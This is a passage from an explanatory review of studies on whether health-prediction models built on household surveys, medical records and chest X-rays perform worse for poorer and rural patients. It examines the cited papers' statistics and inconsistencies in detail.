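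The data are also free. Oxford researcher Abdel Ghany (2026) reports in *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee that the DHS Program ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025. For 86 countries, it was the only source of yearly estimates of child or adult deaths.

Much African research on predicting health starts from household surveys. *Learning from waste* (2026) describes a study that predicted access to toilets using data from more than 500,000 households in 34 countries. *Comparative machine learning survival models for under-five mortality in Southern Africa* (Nephawe, Safari and colleagues, 2026) used DHS birth histories to predict children's survival to age five.

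Models built on household surveys might help because wealth alone is a poor guide to who is at risk. *Better individual-level risk models can improve the targeting and life-saving potential* reports that, across 22 sub-Saharan countries, the 10% of births ranked riskiest by wealth accounted for only 12% of infant deaths, little better than picking births at random. When the models also used other risk factors, the riskiest 10% accounted for 21%. But such a model could still predict poorly for the poorest households.

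### Testing one fifth at a time

To check for a gap, a researcher sorts the test records into wealth quintiles and calculates the AUC within each one. Researchers can compare rural and urban homes the same way.

The AUC within a single wealth fifth measures something narrower than the overall AUC. When a condition is more common among the poor, a model can raise its overall AUC by giving poor children higher risk scores than rich ones. Everyone in the poorest fifth is poor, so there the model has to rely on other differences to tell which children have the condition. A model that used only wealth could have a fairly high overall AUC but do hardly better than guessing within each fifth.

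Chance also matters more, because each test uses only a fifth of the records. With m sick people, n healthy people and an AUC of A, a standard approximation for the AUC's standard error (SE) is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m × n)

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. If A is 0.70, the margin is ±0.07 with 100 sick and 100 healthy children, and ±0.02 with 1,000 of each. Real margins are somewhat wider because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours, who resemble one another. Most studies of survey models don't report the margin for each wealth fifth, but this formula can estimate it roughly.

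### Nigeria and thirteen other countries

The largest gap in AUC comes from a model of early childhood development. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development*, used MICS data on 357,709 children aged two to four. Caregivers reported what each child could do, and a child counted as on track if they met the milestones in at least three of four areas: early reading and counting, physical skills, learning, and social and emotional skills. The model predicted whether a child was on track from 11 facts, including the child's height for age, the mother's schooling, the household's wealth score and the number of children's books at home. Fahim and Karim calculated AUCs by wealth in two countries.

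| Wealth quintile | Nigeria | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| Second | 0.713 | 0.808 |
| Middle | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Fourth | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Richest | 0.887 | 0.881 |

In Nigeria the model predicts about equally well for the three poorest fifths and much better for the two richest. A programme that focused only on the poorest fifth would therefore miss most of the children for whom it predicts less well.

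Fahim and Karim give no confidence intervals for these figures and do not report how many children were in each fifth. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gaps between richest and poorest, which are 0.175 in Nigeria and 0.103 in Bangladesh. Even with just 200 children per fifth, half of them on track, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.09 in Nigeria and ±0.08 in Bangladesh.

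A bigger problem is that Fahim and Karim compare several models and do not name the one behind the table. It was probably not the model they trained without Bangladeshi children, because that one had an AUC of 0.753 in Bangladesh, lower than for any wealth fifth in the table. Some of their other results conflict. In two tests that both left Kazakhstan out of training, they report AUCs of 0.745 and 0.930 for the country, a bigger difference than the gap between rich and poor Nigerians. They also describe the data as covering 44 countries, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa, but their full list of results has 42 surveys from about 36 countries, six of them African. The direction of the gap between rich and poor seems credible, but its size is uncertain.

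Ja'afar and Uthman (2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction for anaemia, a shortage of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood. In *Predicting Childhood Anaemia in Nigeria*, they trained 16 kinds of model on data from 13,136 children in Nigeria's 2018 DHS, 59% of whom had anaemia. The best model averaged the votes of many decision trees and had an AUC of 0.83. Its AUC was 0.80 in the poorest fifth and 0.86 in the richest, and ranged from 0.79 in the north-east to 0.85 in the south-south. Assuming they scored these groups on the 30% of children held back from training, the margin of error on the difference between richest and poorest is about ±0.04, so the gap of 0.06 is probably not due to chance alone.

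The overall figure may be too high. Ja'afar and Uthman split the children at random, so siblings and neighbours could be divided between the training and test sets. The inputs included local temperature, population and distance to water, which are the same for every child in a sampled village. A flexible model could use these values to identify the village and base its predictions on how common anaemia was there in the training data. Logistic regression, a simpler method much less able to do this, had an AUC of only 0.56 on the same data. If the best model partly relied on identifying villages, it would predict less accurately in villages that the interviewers never visited, and the wealth gap there could be larger or smaller.

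The anaemia gap mostly disappears outside Nigeria. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of model on DHS data from 68,856 children in 16 countries, including ten in Africa but not Nigeria. In the 13 countries with enough data to compare groups, AUC did not consistently rise or fall with wealth, and it differed little between rural and urban children. In Liberia, however, all four models did better in the richest fifth. AUC varied more by the child's age and, in some countries, by the mother's schooling.

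This is the broadest test of the question, but it could easily miss a modest gap. Brima and colleagues show each group's AUC as a colour on a scale from 0.5 to 1, and most of the models' AUCs were in the 0.6s, so differences of a few points are hard to see. Liberia contributed 2,048 children, or about 400 per fifth, so the AUC for each fifth has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 9,002 children, a gap like Nigeria's would be harder to miss. The models were also fairly weak overall, so even with equal AUCs near 0.65, rich and poor children would both get a mediocre tool.

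### Three results from Bangladesh

Three studies used data on young children in Bangladesh, and their results differ on which groups the models work better for. A model of child development worked better for richer children, while a model of deaths before age five seemed to work better in poorer places.

Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, trained that model on DHS births from 2011 and 2014, used the 2017 survey to choose its design, and tested it on the 2022 survey. The model's AUC was 0.730 on the test data, which covered 11,538 births and 355 deaths. They then calculated an AUC for each of the country's eight divisions, its largest administrative regions.

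| Division, poorest first | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | 43 | 0.735 |
| Rangpur | 50 | 0.725 |
| Barisal | 43 | 0.730 |
| Sylhet | 63 | 0.753 |
| Chittagong | 58 | 0.725 |
| Rajshahi | 28 | 0.756 |
| Khulna | 29 | 0.700 |
| Dhaka | 41 | 0.667 |

The correlation between a division's wealth in 2022 and its AUC was −0.63 (p = 0.09), and with wealth over the whole study period it was −0.75 (p = 0.03). (The paper's introduction gives a range of −0.63 to −0.65, which does not match these results.) When the researchers shuffled the model's predictions among the births 5,000 times, to break any real link between wealth and accuracy, about one shuffle in ten still produced a correlation at least as strong as −0.63. Fahim and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

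Even that may overstate the evidence. Among the six poorest divisions, AUC tends to rise slightly with wealth, so the negative correlation depends entirely on Khulna and Dhaka. Dhaka had only 41 deaths, so its AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.09, and the AUCs of the other seven divisions all fall within it. Division is also a crude measure of wealth. Dhaka division contains slums as well as many of the country's richest families, and an average for the whole division cannot show for which of them the model predicts poorly.

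Fahim and Karim worked on both the development study and the study of deaths, but the two papers explain their gaps in opposite ways. The development paper attributes the lower AUC among the poorest to worse data or a more unpredictable environment in poor households. The paper on deaths argues that poverty makes deaths easier to predict, because surveys record poor sanitation and similar causes. Many of the remaining deaths in richer places come from birth defects and complications that interviewers do not record. Both explanations could be right because the outcomes differ, but neither paper tested its explanation.

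One result from the study of deaths fits its explanation poorly. Removing wealth, education, residence and the mother's age from the model lowered the AUC only from 0.730 to 0.716, while removing birth history, such as the spacing between births, lowered it to 0.638. If the predictions depended mostly on poverty, the first drop should have been larger, although birth history may itself partly reflect poverty.

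Fahim and colleagues use this explanation to argue that equal AUCs are the wrong goal here. In their view, Dhaka's low AUC is not the model's fault, because no model could predict those deaths from survey answers. That is reasonable if they are right about the causes. But someone could use the same argument to excuse a model that does worse for the poor, so it needs evidence each time it is made.

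The third outcome, stunting, means being very short for one's age, usually after long undernourishment. Haque and Kabir (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh*, trained models on DHS data from 2007, 2011 and 2014. They tested them on children from the same years who were left out of training, and on children from 2018 and 2022. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

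On the older data, the model did better for urban children than for rural ones, and better for the middle and richest fifths than for the two poorest. On the 2018 and 2022 data, it did better for rural children. Its balanced accuracy was highest for the second-poorest fifth in both later surveys, and in 2022 it did worse for the two richest fifths.

Haque and Kabir show these differences in a chart without intervals. For all 1,963 children tested in 2022, the 95% interval ran from 62.0% to 67.1%. An interval for one fifth of them would be roughly eleven points wide, so some of the differences between fifths are probably noise. The rural advantage is a little more convincing because it appeared in two separate surveys.

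Stunting fell from 40% of the sampled children in 2007 to 23% in 2022. The model's sensitivity was 72.6% on the older data and 53.1% in 2022, while its specificity rose from 62.5% to 75.7%. This is probably because living conditions had improved and the model therefore gave lower scores to nearly everyone, including children who were still stunted. It missed about a quarter of stunted children in the older data and almost half in 2022, yet its balanced accuracy fell by only about three points.

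### Similar averages, unequal detection

The same thing can happen between rich and poor people within one survey. *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India, a national survey outside the DHS programme, to predict overweight, underweight and a large waist in 55,647 adults aged 45 and over. The study grouped people by monthly spending per person. These are the main model's results for the lowest and highest spending fifths, with balanced accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

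| Outcome and spending group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight, lowest fifth | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Overweight, highest fifth | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Large waist, lowest fifth | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Large waist, highest fifth | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The model misses 63% of overweight people in the lowest spending group but only 16% in the highest, where it also wrongly flags about half of those who are not overweight. Its balanced accuracy is nearly the same in the two groups despite these differences. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.33–0.41 in the lowest group and 0.82–0.86 in the highest, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Overweight is more common among people who spend more, and using a single threshold for everyone probably accounts for most of the difference.

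The model was much worse at finding underweight people. With all the predictors included, it caught only 15% of them. Nearly a third of underweight adults were in the lowest spending fifth, so poorer people would bear much of the harm from these misses. Lee and colleagues found no notable difference in AUC by spending for this outcome, but accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, was higher for those who spent more. Accuracy is a weak sign of quality when a condition is rare. Only 18.5% of the sample was underweight, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 81.5% of the time, almost as often as this one (81.7%).

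### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The studies of anaemia, development and deaths compared groups by AUC, which would not reveal a gap like the Indian one. In those studies, the gap might also run the other way. Anaemia, for example, is more common among poor children, so a single threshold would tend to catch more of the sick children in poor homes but also raise more false alarms there.

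None of these studies reports calibration by wealth group, although it matters for any programme that rations help by predicted risk. Fahim and colleagues come closest, reporting a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened) for each division. It ranged from 0.021 in Khulna to 0.042 in Sylhet, where lower is better. But predicting the division's average death rate for every child would have scored about 0.022 in Khulna and 0.043 in Sylhet. The scores therefore mainly reflect how common deaths were, and are little help in judging whether the predicted risks are right for the poorest families.

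Some outcomes are also easier to observe than others. Interviewers measure haemoglobin with the same portable device in every home, but they learn about a child's development by asking the caregiver, whose answers may depend on schooling. This could help explain why the development study found the widest gap, though it would not explain the Nigerian anaemia result. Brima and colleagues suggest that anaemia was hard to predict in Liberia and Sierra Leone partly because their DHS predictors did not capture malaria or inherited blood disorders, which cause some cases.

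Test design also affects how well a model appears to predict. Fahim and colleagues ran their model of deaths in Bangladesh under several designs and found larger differences between designs than between kinds of model. The AUC was 0.775 when they mixed all the survey years before splitting them at random, 0.730 when they tested on a later survey, and 0.669 when they trained and tested within 2022 alone. Much of the difference came from which births were in the test set. The range is wider than the wealth gap in the Nigerian anaemia study, so wealth gaps from studies with different designs are not strictly comparable.

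Survey year may matter for a similar reason. The Bangladeshi stunting model favoured urban children in data from its training years but rural children in later data. A study using only the older surveys would have reported only the urban advantage.

### Taking a model across a border

A country without a recent survey might use a model trained on data from other countries. Brima and colleagues tested this for anaemia by training models on 15 countries and testing them on the sixteenth. The AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.69, compared with 0.53 to 0.76 for models trained and tested within one country. The average drop in AUC was modest, and AUC varied more between countries than between types of model.

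Using a model trained on a single other country's data was riskier. Most pairs of countries gave AUCs between 0.55 and 0.72, but some models trained on smaller or less typical populations, such as Armenia's or Jordan's, did much worse elsewhere. The lowest AUC was about 0.40, which is worse than random guessing. How well models transferred between countries also depended on the direction. Models trained in Ghana worked comparatively well in other countries, but models trained elsewhere did poorly in Ghana.

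Fahim and Karim ran the same kind of test for child development. For the six African surveys they list, the AUC without any local training data was 0.80 in Sierra Leone, 0.75 in Nigeria, 0.74 in Lesotho, 0.71 in Ghana, 0.64 in The Gambia and 0.62 in Malawi. The highest figures came from places such as Jamaica and Uzbekistan (both above 0.95), and the lowest from Pakistan's Balochistan province (0.54) and Afghanistan (0.57). This looks like the gap between rich and poor households on a world scale, but Sierra Leone did better than Argentina (0.67), which is much richer. The exact figures deserve caution because the results for Kazakhstan conflict.

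Wealth scores add to the difficulty because each survey has its own scale. A household in Mali may be far poorer than one in Armenia with the same score, and a model trained on one country's survey and used in the other cannot detect this difference.

### From a survey to a working tool

Unlike hospital records, household surveys include people who never reach a hospital, which is a clear advantage for testing models. If a model ranks the poorest children inaccurately when trained interviewers have collected the answers, it is unlikely to do better when a busy nurse or a parent types them in. A good result is weaker evidence that a health app will work, because many surveyed families have no smartphone to run it.

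Interviewers measure anaemia and stunting during the same visit in which they collect the predictors. A health worker who has a finger-prick device or a measuring board would do better to use it than to rely on a model's prediction. A model might still help health workers decide which households to test first, but a retrospective test cannot show whether it would find more sick children than their own judgement.

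Timing is a harder problem for deaths. In the 2022 Bangladeshi data, the tenth of children with the highest scores included 152 (43%) of the 355 who died, or one death for every 7.6 children flagged. But 71% of the deaths happened within 28 days of birth, and the model relies on facts known only after delivery, such as the baby's size. A health worker would have to collect the answers, run the model and get the baby to care within days, or sometimes hours. The retrospective test counts all 152 children as found, however little time there would have been to help them. That time is probably shortest for families far from a hospital.

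Studies that use surveys also leave people out, because many records are incomplete. Brima and colleagues dropped 80,493 of their 152,230 records because the child had no anaemia result. More than half of the remaining records lacked at least one other answer, which they filled in with a typical value. They warn that children with blood results may differ from those without in wealth and access to care. Haque and Kabir kept only children with complete records, which left 1,963 of the 8,784 in the 2022 survey. If poor families are more likely to have incomplete records, a fairness test on the remaining records could miss some of the children it most needs to cover.

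A model that works equally well for rich and poor children today may not do so in five years, as the Bangladeshi stunting results show. Researchers need new surveys to detect such a change. The United States ended the DHS Program in January 2025, so many countries may have no new DHS round for repeating these tests.

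## Do models built on medical records and scans fail poorer patients?

Clinics and hospitals hold data that household surveys lack, such as prescriptions, laboratory results and X-rays. But a medical record exists only for someone who came for care. A child who sees a doctor only in emergencies has a thinner record than one who goes for regular check-ups, so a model built on records may have less data on poorer children. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because medical records seldom include a family's income.

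### Asthma in Minnesota

In 2022, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Minnesota, got round the problem by linking each child's address to public property-tax data on the home's value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms. They standardised the four figures and added them up to give each family a housing-based score of socio-economic status. They then compared children in the lowest quarter of the scale with everyone else.

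The clinic already had two models that predicted which children with asthma would have an exacerbation (a serious flare-up) within a year. A naive Bayes model used five facts, such as past flare-ups and medication, and treated each as a separate piece of evidence. A gradient boosting model added the outputs of many small decision trees and also used race and the housing score. The researchers judged both by the balanced error rate, which averages the share of children with exacerbations who were missed and the share of children without them who were flagged. It equals one minus balanced accuracy, and random guessing gives 0.5.

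The test group had 113 children, 107 of whom had a housing score. The published rates imply these counts:

| Model and result | Poorest quarter (15 children) | Others (92 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes: flare-ups caught | 3 of 8 | 17 of 29 |
| Naive Bayes: false alarms | 3 of 7 | 23 of 63 |
| Naive Bayes: balanced error rate | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Gradient boosting: flare-ups caught | 4 of 8 | 22 of 29 |
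| Gradient boosting: false alarms | 4 of 7 | 39 of 63 |
| Gradient boosting: balanced error rate | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The first model's balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest children, and the second model's was 1.25 times as high. Neither model did better than guessing for those children. Most of the gap came from missed flare-ups rather than false alarms.

The researchers treated a ratio above 1.25 as meaningful, but with so few children, one or two cases can change the result. If the first model had caught one more of the eight poorer children who had a flare-up, its ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.19. Catching two more would have lowered it to 1.03. The researchers gave no confidence intervals and called their findings preliminary.

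They also wrote that the gap by status was larger than the gaps by age, sex and race, but their own results contradict this. The first model's balanced error rate was 1.75 times as high for boys as for girls, and the second model's was 1.57 times as high for children under 12 as for older ones. The second model's ratio between other children and non-Hispanic white children was 1.48, although the paper's text gives 1.04. With groups this small, some large ratios will appear by chance, and the ratio for status could be one of them.

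The choice of poverty measure also mattered. The researchers tried a common alternative, an index that scores the deprivation of a whole neighbourhood. It put only six of the test children in the most deprived group, and none of them had a flare-up, so the researchers could not calculate the model's sensitivity (the share of flare-ups it caught) for that group. The housing score put 15 children in the poorest group, and eight of them had a flare-up.

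To explain the gap, the researchers looked at what was missing from the records. Among the children used for training, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorest quarter (9 of 22) and 24% of the others (24 of 102). In the test group, the figures were 53% and 25%. Data on smoking exposure, missed school days and how well families kept to treatment were also missing more often for poorer children. Poorer children were slightly more likely to meet the criteria for asthma without having a diagnosis, at 12% (4 of 34) against 9.8% (11 of 112), but these counts are small.

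Missing information can plausibly lower accuracy, but this study did not test whether it did. The first model had the larger gap between richer and poorer children, yet none of its five inputs was among the seven items the researchers checked for missing data. Missing severity data, for example, cannot have directly affected its predictions, because it did not use severity. The missing data may still be a sign that poorer children's records were incomplete in general, including in the items the model did use. A direct test would compare richer and poorer children whose records are equally complete.

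No larger study has yet settled the question. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 US studies of low-income patients, including the Mayo study, and none of the other 16 repeats the Mayo test on a larger group of children. Razzano rated the Mayo study at high risk of bias because it covered a single site and did not report calibration. Fifteen of the 17 studies received the same rating, mostly because nobody had tested the models on patients from elsewhere. The review also describes the 41% as children with missing records, but the figure refers only to missing asthma severity.

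### Lung disease in Pune

An experiment in India examined another possible cause, that developers train models on too few poor patients. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, used data on 320 people in Pune, 87 of them healthy. The aim was to help general practitioners recognise asthma, allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that smoking often causes.

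The team built one model per condition using logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the weighted inputs. The inputs were answers to a questionnaire and a reading from a peak flow meter, a cheap device that measures how fast a person can breathe out. Every participant also had a full set of lung tests, which an experienced chest physician used to make the diagnosis. Poor and rich patients therefore had equally complete data and equally careful diagnoses, which is rarely true of ordinary medical records.

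The models for asthma and allergic rhinitis worked about equally well for poorer and better-off patients. The COPD model had a moderately higher AUC for better-off patients. Fletcher and colleagues then set aside 58 patients for testing, half of them poorer, and trained the models on 140 others. They lowered the share of poorer patients in the training group from 50% to 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and repeated the training 1,000 times with different patients. Accuracy barely changed for any of the three conditions, though the allergic rhinitis results varied more from run to run when the training group included few poorer patients.

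A shortage of poor patients in the training data therefore did not seem to cause the COPD gap. But the 1,000 repetitions changed only the training group, and the model was tested on the same 58 people each time. Only 47 participants had COPD, so a test group with the same mix would contain about nine of them, four or five on each side of the comparison, and repeating the training cannot make up for so few. The result also may not apply to models that learn from images, which need far more training data than logistic regression on a short questionnaire.

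Fletcher and colleagues suspected smoking instead. The better-off patients were mostly non-smokers, while about half of the poorer group smoked, and smoking had a large weight in the COPD model. They argued that the model predicted more accurately in a uniform group. This is open to doubt, because a useful risk factor that varies within a group normally helps a model rank its members. The explanation works if the model relied on smoking in a way that caused errors, such as scoring healthy smokers above non-smokers with COPD. The team did not test this, but the model also did better for women, none of whom smoked (AUC 0.936), than for men, about 55% of whom did (AUC 0.885).

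Before releasing the model in an app for doctors, the team chose a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were equal for men and women. The threshold slightly lowered accuracy for women and gave similar results for the two status groups.

The team then corrected for how common each disease was. Researchers had recruited sick people on purpose, so the model would have overstated risk in an ordinary clinic. They recorded the diagnoses of 200 consecutive patients at the main clinic and changed the model's starting value, β₀, to match:

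new β₀ = old β₀ + log(π / (1 − π)) − log(p / (1 − p))

Here π is the share of clinic patients with the disease and p is the share in the training data. If p were 15% and π were 5%, the correction would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 23%. A rural clinic with a different mix of patients would need its own correction. The correction is the same for every patient. If COPD is more common among a clinic's poorer patients, the predicted risks could therefore be right on average but too low for them and too high for the rest.

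### Models that work better for poorer patients

Two American studies found the opposite gap. One, *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (Campbell, Bose and Masino, 2024), used electronic health records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to tell children who had just become obese from children of healthy weight. It matched 4,777 children from each group and used Medicaid coverage as the sign of low income. The inputs were 70 patterns of diagnoses, such as asthma at the previous visit, along with age, sex, race and insurance.

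All four kinds of model tested did better for children on Medicaid. The two best had an AUC of 0.80 for those children and 0.76 for the rest, averaged over 200 random splits of the data. The standard formula for the error of an AUC, applied to the whole sample, gives a margin of about ±0.02 on the difference, so the gap is small but probably real.

Campbell and colleagues suggested that the diagnoses that best predict obesity are more common among poorer children. Asthma at the previous visit was the strongest predictor in three of the four models. By their figures, 13% of the children on Medicaid had that diagnosis, compared with 7% of the others. The diagnosis helps a model only for children who have it, so it was useful for about twice as large a share of the poorer children. This is a hypothesis, since nobody checked whether the gap disappears among children without asthma.

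The study's selection rules may also have helped. Each child needed a recorded body mass index at two visits, and this and related rules removed 44,851 of the original 49,694 matched pairs. They would have excluded many children with thin records, the group the Mayo team thought a model would fail. The Philadelphia result may therefore hold for poorer children who see a doctor regularly, and the Mayo result for poorer children in general. The two studies differ in disease, city and measure of poverty, which could also explain the different results.

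The second result shows a wider gap, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model* (Wei, Guardo and colleagues, 2023) used a model to predict long COVID, symptoms that persist after a coronavirus infection. The data came from volunteers in All of Us, a US government research programme that recruits extra people from groups medical research has tended to leave out. The model's AUC was 0.947 for people with an income of $50,000 or less and 0.841 for people with more. The AUC was also higher for people who had not spent a year at college (0.908) than for those who had (0.840).

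The researchers called the income difference significant, but their test group of 944 people included fewer than 20 with long COVID. Even if those were split evenly between the two income groups, the margin of error would be about ±0.18, which is larger than the 0.106 difference itself, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers averaged 100 rounds of training and testing, but each round drew on the same few patients.

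If the gap is real, it has at least two possible causes. Wei and colleagues credited the programme's deliberate recruitment of under-represented people. That could explain only part of the gap, because 58% of the weight in each prediction came from an older model trained on different records.

The other possible cause is the way the study identified long COVID. A person in the test group counted as having it only if a doctor had entered a particular diagnosis code, which doctors seldom use. The number of outpatient visits after infection was among the three strongest predictors. If poorer people receive the code only after many visits, while richer people receive it sooner, the model would easily pick out the poorer patients with a code. Those who never saw a doctor would count as healthy. The AUC would then look high for poorer people even though the model missed many who had long COVID.

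### Tuberculosis software in three African countries

Researchers have tested X-ray software for tuberculosis more than most other medical AI in Africa. WHO's target for a triage test, used to decide who gets a laboratory test, is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 commercial products on the same X-rays. The images came from a national survey in South Africa that screened 35,191 people between 2017 and 2019. The study used X-rays from all 258 eligible people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and from 516 randomly chosen people without it. The companies had not seen the images, apart from four files used to check that the software ran.

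The two best products, Lunit and Nexus, had AUCs of about 0.90 and specificity of 67–68% at 90% sensitivity, close to the target. Seven others had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.88, and the remaining three did worse. The weakest, RADIFY, caught 43% of cases at a threshold giving about 70% specificity. A health ministry's choice of product could therefore matter more to patients than many of the differences between patient groups.

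The figures probably overstate the software's accuracy somewhat. The survey gave laboratory tests only to people who had symptoms or whose X-ray looked abnormal to a doctor. It therefore missed anyone with tuberculosis who had no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray, and software would find those cases hardest.

A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. In an earlier evaluation, the product CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In the South African sample, the same threshold would catch only 64%, and it would have to fall to 3 to reach 90%. With thresholds at the midpoint of their scales, which some manufacturers recommend, Nexus caught 89% of cases while two other products caught fewer than half.

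In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) tested InferRead, one of the 12 products, on 1,890 X-rays. Its AUC was 0.81, somewhat lower than in South Africa. Reaching 90% sensitivity required a threshold so low that specificity was only 39%. At that threshold, the software flagged 1,234 people, 261 of whom had tuberculosis, and missed 28 others with the disease. A clinic using it this way would avoid only about a third of its laboratory tests.

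A third evaluation comes from a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, that treats people with advanced HIV, whose immune systems are badly weakened. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, examined a year of its records. Mozambique's tuberculosis programme was using the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 for the qXR software until it could set its own. At that threshold, qXR flagged 58 of the 116 patients whom doctors diagnosed with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 50%, and its specificity was 92%. In South Africa, an earlier version had caught 81% of cases at the same threshold.

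The comparison is inexact because doctors in Maputo made most of the diagnoses from symptoms and other signs. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of the 116, so some of the 58 "missed" patients may not have had tuberculosis. However, the software flagged 13 of the 24 confirmed cases (54%), so doubtful diagnoses probably don't explain the low sensitivity.

A lower threshold would help only a little. If the clinic had also followed up every X-ray that the software classified as abnormal but not suggestive of tuberculosis, sensitivity would have risen to 63% and specificity would have fallen to 82%. The other 43 patients had X-rays that the software classified as normal. Tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV often leaves few signs on an X-ray, and lowering the threshold can't detect disease that the image doesn't show. The software also analysed X-rays from only 238 of the clinic's 487 new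 patients.

### Rural clinics in China

Large rural tests of the same kind of software come from China, where 70% of tuberculosis cases occur in the countryside. In *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a Chinese product, JF CXR-1, on 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres, the small public clinics that serve much of rural China. Its developer had trained it on about 300,000 X-rays from township hospitals, so the training images resembled those in the test.

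The software caught 92% of the cases that an expert panel identified, while the centres' own radiologists caught 33%. Specificity was 95% for the software and 99% for the radiologists. The experts re-examined only the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, so any case that both missed counted as healthy. The 92% and 33% figures are therefore probably too high, but the gap between them is so wide that this hardly affects the comparison.

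The radiologists then saw the software's results and could change their minds. The software had flagged 226 people whom they had judged free of active tuberculosis, and the experts agreed with the software in 51 of those cases. The radiologists accepted 30 of the 226 flags. Even if all 30 were correct, 21 of the 51 patients would still have left without a referral.

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports a similar gap on a larger scale. It covers 93,319 patients at 7 county-level and 32 township-level facilities in Yichang from 2022 to 2024, and 273 of the patients had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The software flagged 229 of these (84%), while radiologists had identified 70 (26%) in their original reports.

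For a rural patient, it may be fairer to compare a program with the care now available in the village than with the same program in a city hospital. Even if it is slightly less accurate in the village, the program could still be a large improvement. But a health system that gave cities good software and good radiologists, and villages only the software, would still be unequal.

### What the tuberculosis studies can say about poverty

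None of the African evaluations reports accuracy by wealth or compares rural with urban patients. Each groups people in other ways, if at all.

| Evaluation | Setting | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | National survey, South Africa | Age, sex, HIV, past tuberculosis, symptoms, smoking |
| Somwe and colleagues | Lusaka, Zambia | Age, sex, HIV, past tuberculosis, symptoms |
| Ruano Camps and colleagues | HIV clinic in Maputo, Mozambique | None; all patients had advanced HIV |
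| *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* | Clinics and communities, Uganda | Age, sex |
| Cao and colleagues | Township health centres, China | Age, sex, smoking, past tuberculosis |
| *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* | County and township facilities, China | Region, level of facility, age, sex, type of patient |

The Yichang study comes closest to a rural comparison, since township facilities are generally more rural than county ones. In that study, 83% of patients had not gone beyond middle school. Cao and colleagues recorded each patient's schooling but did not report accuracy by schooling level.

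Past tuberculosis is the most useful of these groupings for studying poverty, because tuberculosis is concentrated among poor people and leaves scars that software can mistake for a new infection. In Lusaka, the AUC was 0.71 for people with past tuberculosis, compared with 0.81 overall. In South Africa, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 had a specificity of 37% for people with past tuberculosis and 87% for others. Its sensitivity was higher for people with past tuberculosis, at 87% compared with 77% for others.

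Suppose, for example, that 30% of poorer patients and 10% of richer ones have had tuberculosis before, and that the software is otherwise equally accurate for both groups. The South African figures would then give a specificity of 72% for poorer patients and 82% for richer ones, and a sensitivity of 80% and 78%. Poorer patients would have a higher rate of false alarms, but the software would not miss a larger share of their cases.

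HIV status is a less reliable guide to how models perform for poorer patients. AUCs were generally lower for people with HIV in both the South African and Zambian studies, but the differences were not statistically significant. HIV is also sometimes more common among wealthier people, as in the Tanzanian survey. The Maputo result concerns advanced disease, which may be more common among people who live far from a clinic and start treatment late, but the study did not record whether its patients were poor.

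Most products in South Africa also did worse for people aged 55 and over than for those under 35. Patients may be older in villages that young adults have left to work in cities, which would lower accuracy there even if rural life itself made no difference. But rural patients who reach care late may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. Because these differences would have opposite effects on accuracy, the existing groupings are not enough to predict whether the products do better or worse for rural patients, or by how much.

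Models built on medical records would be harder to test in Africa, because most health ministries there collect monthly totals rather than records of individual patients. For X-rays, some of the necessary data may already exist. The South African survey sampled people by area, so researchers could in principle sort its images into rural and urban. If the 258 people with tuberculosis were split evenly between the two groups, a comparison could detect a difference in AUC of about 0.05 or more for the best products.

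## Do language models serve poorer and rural patients as well?

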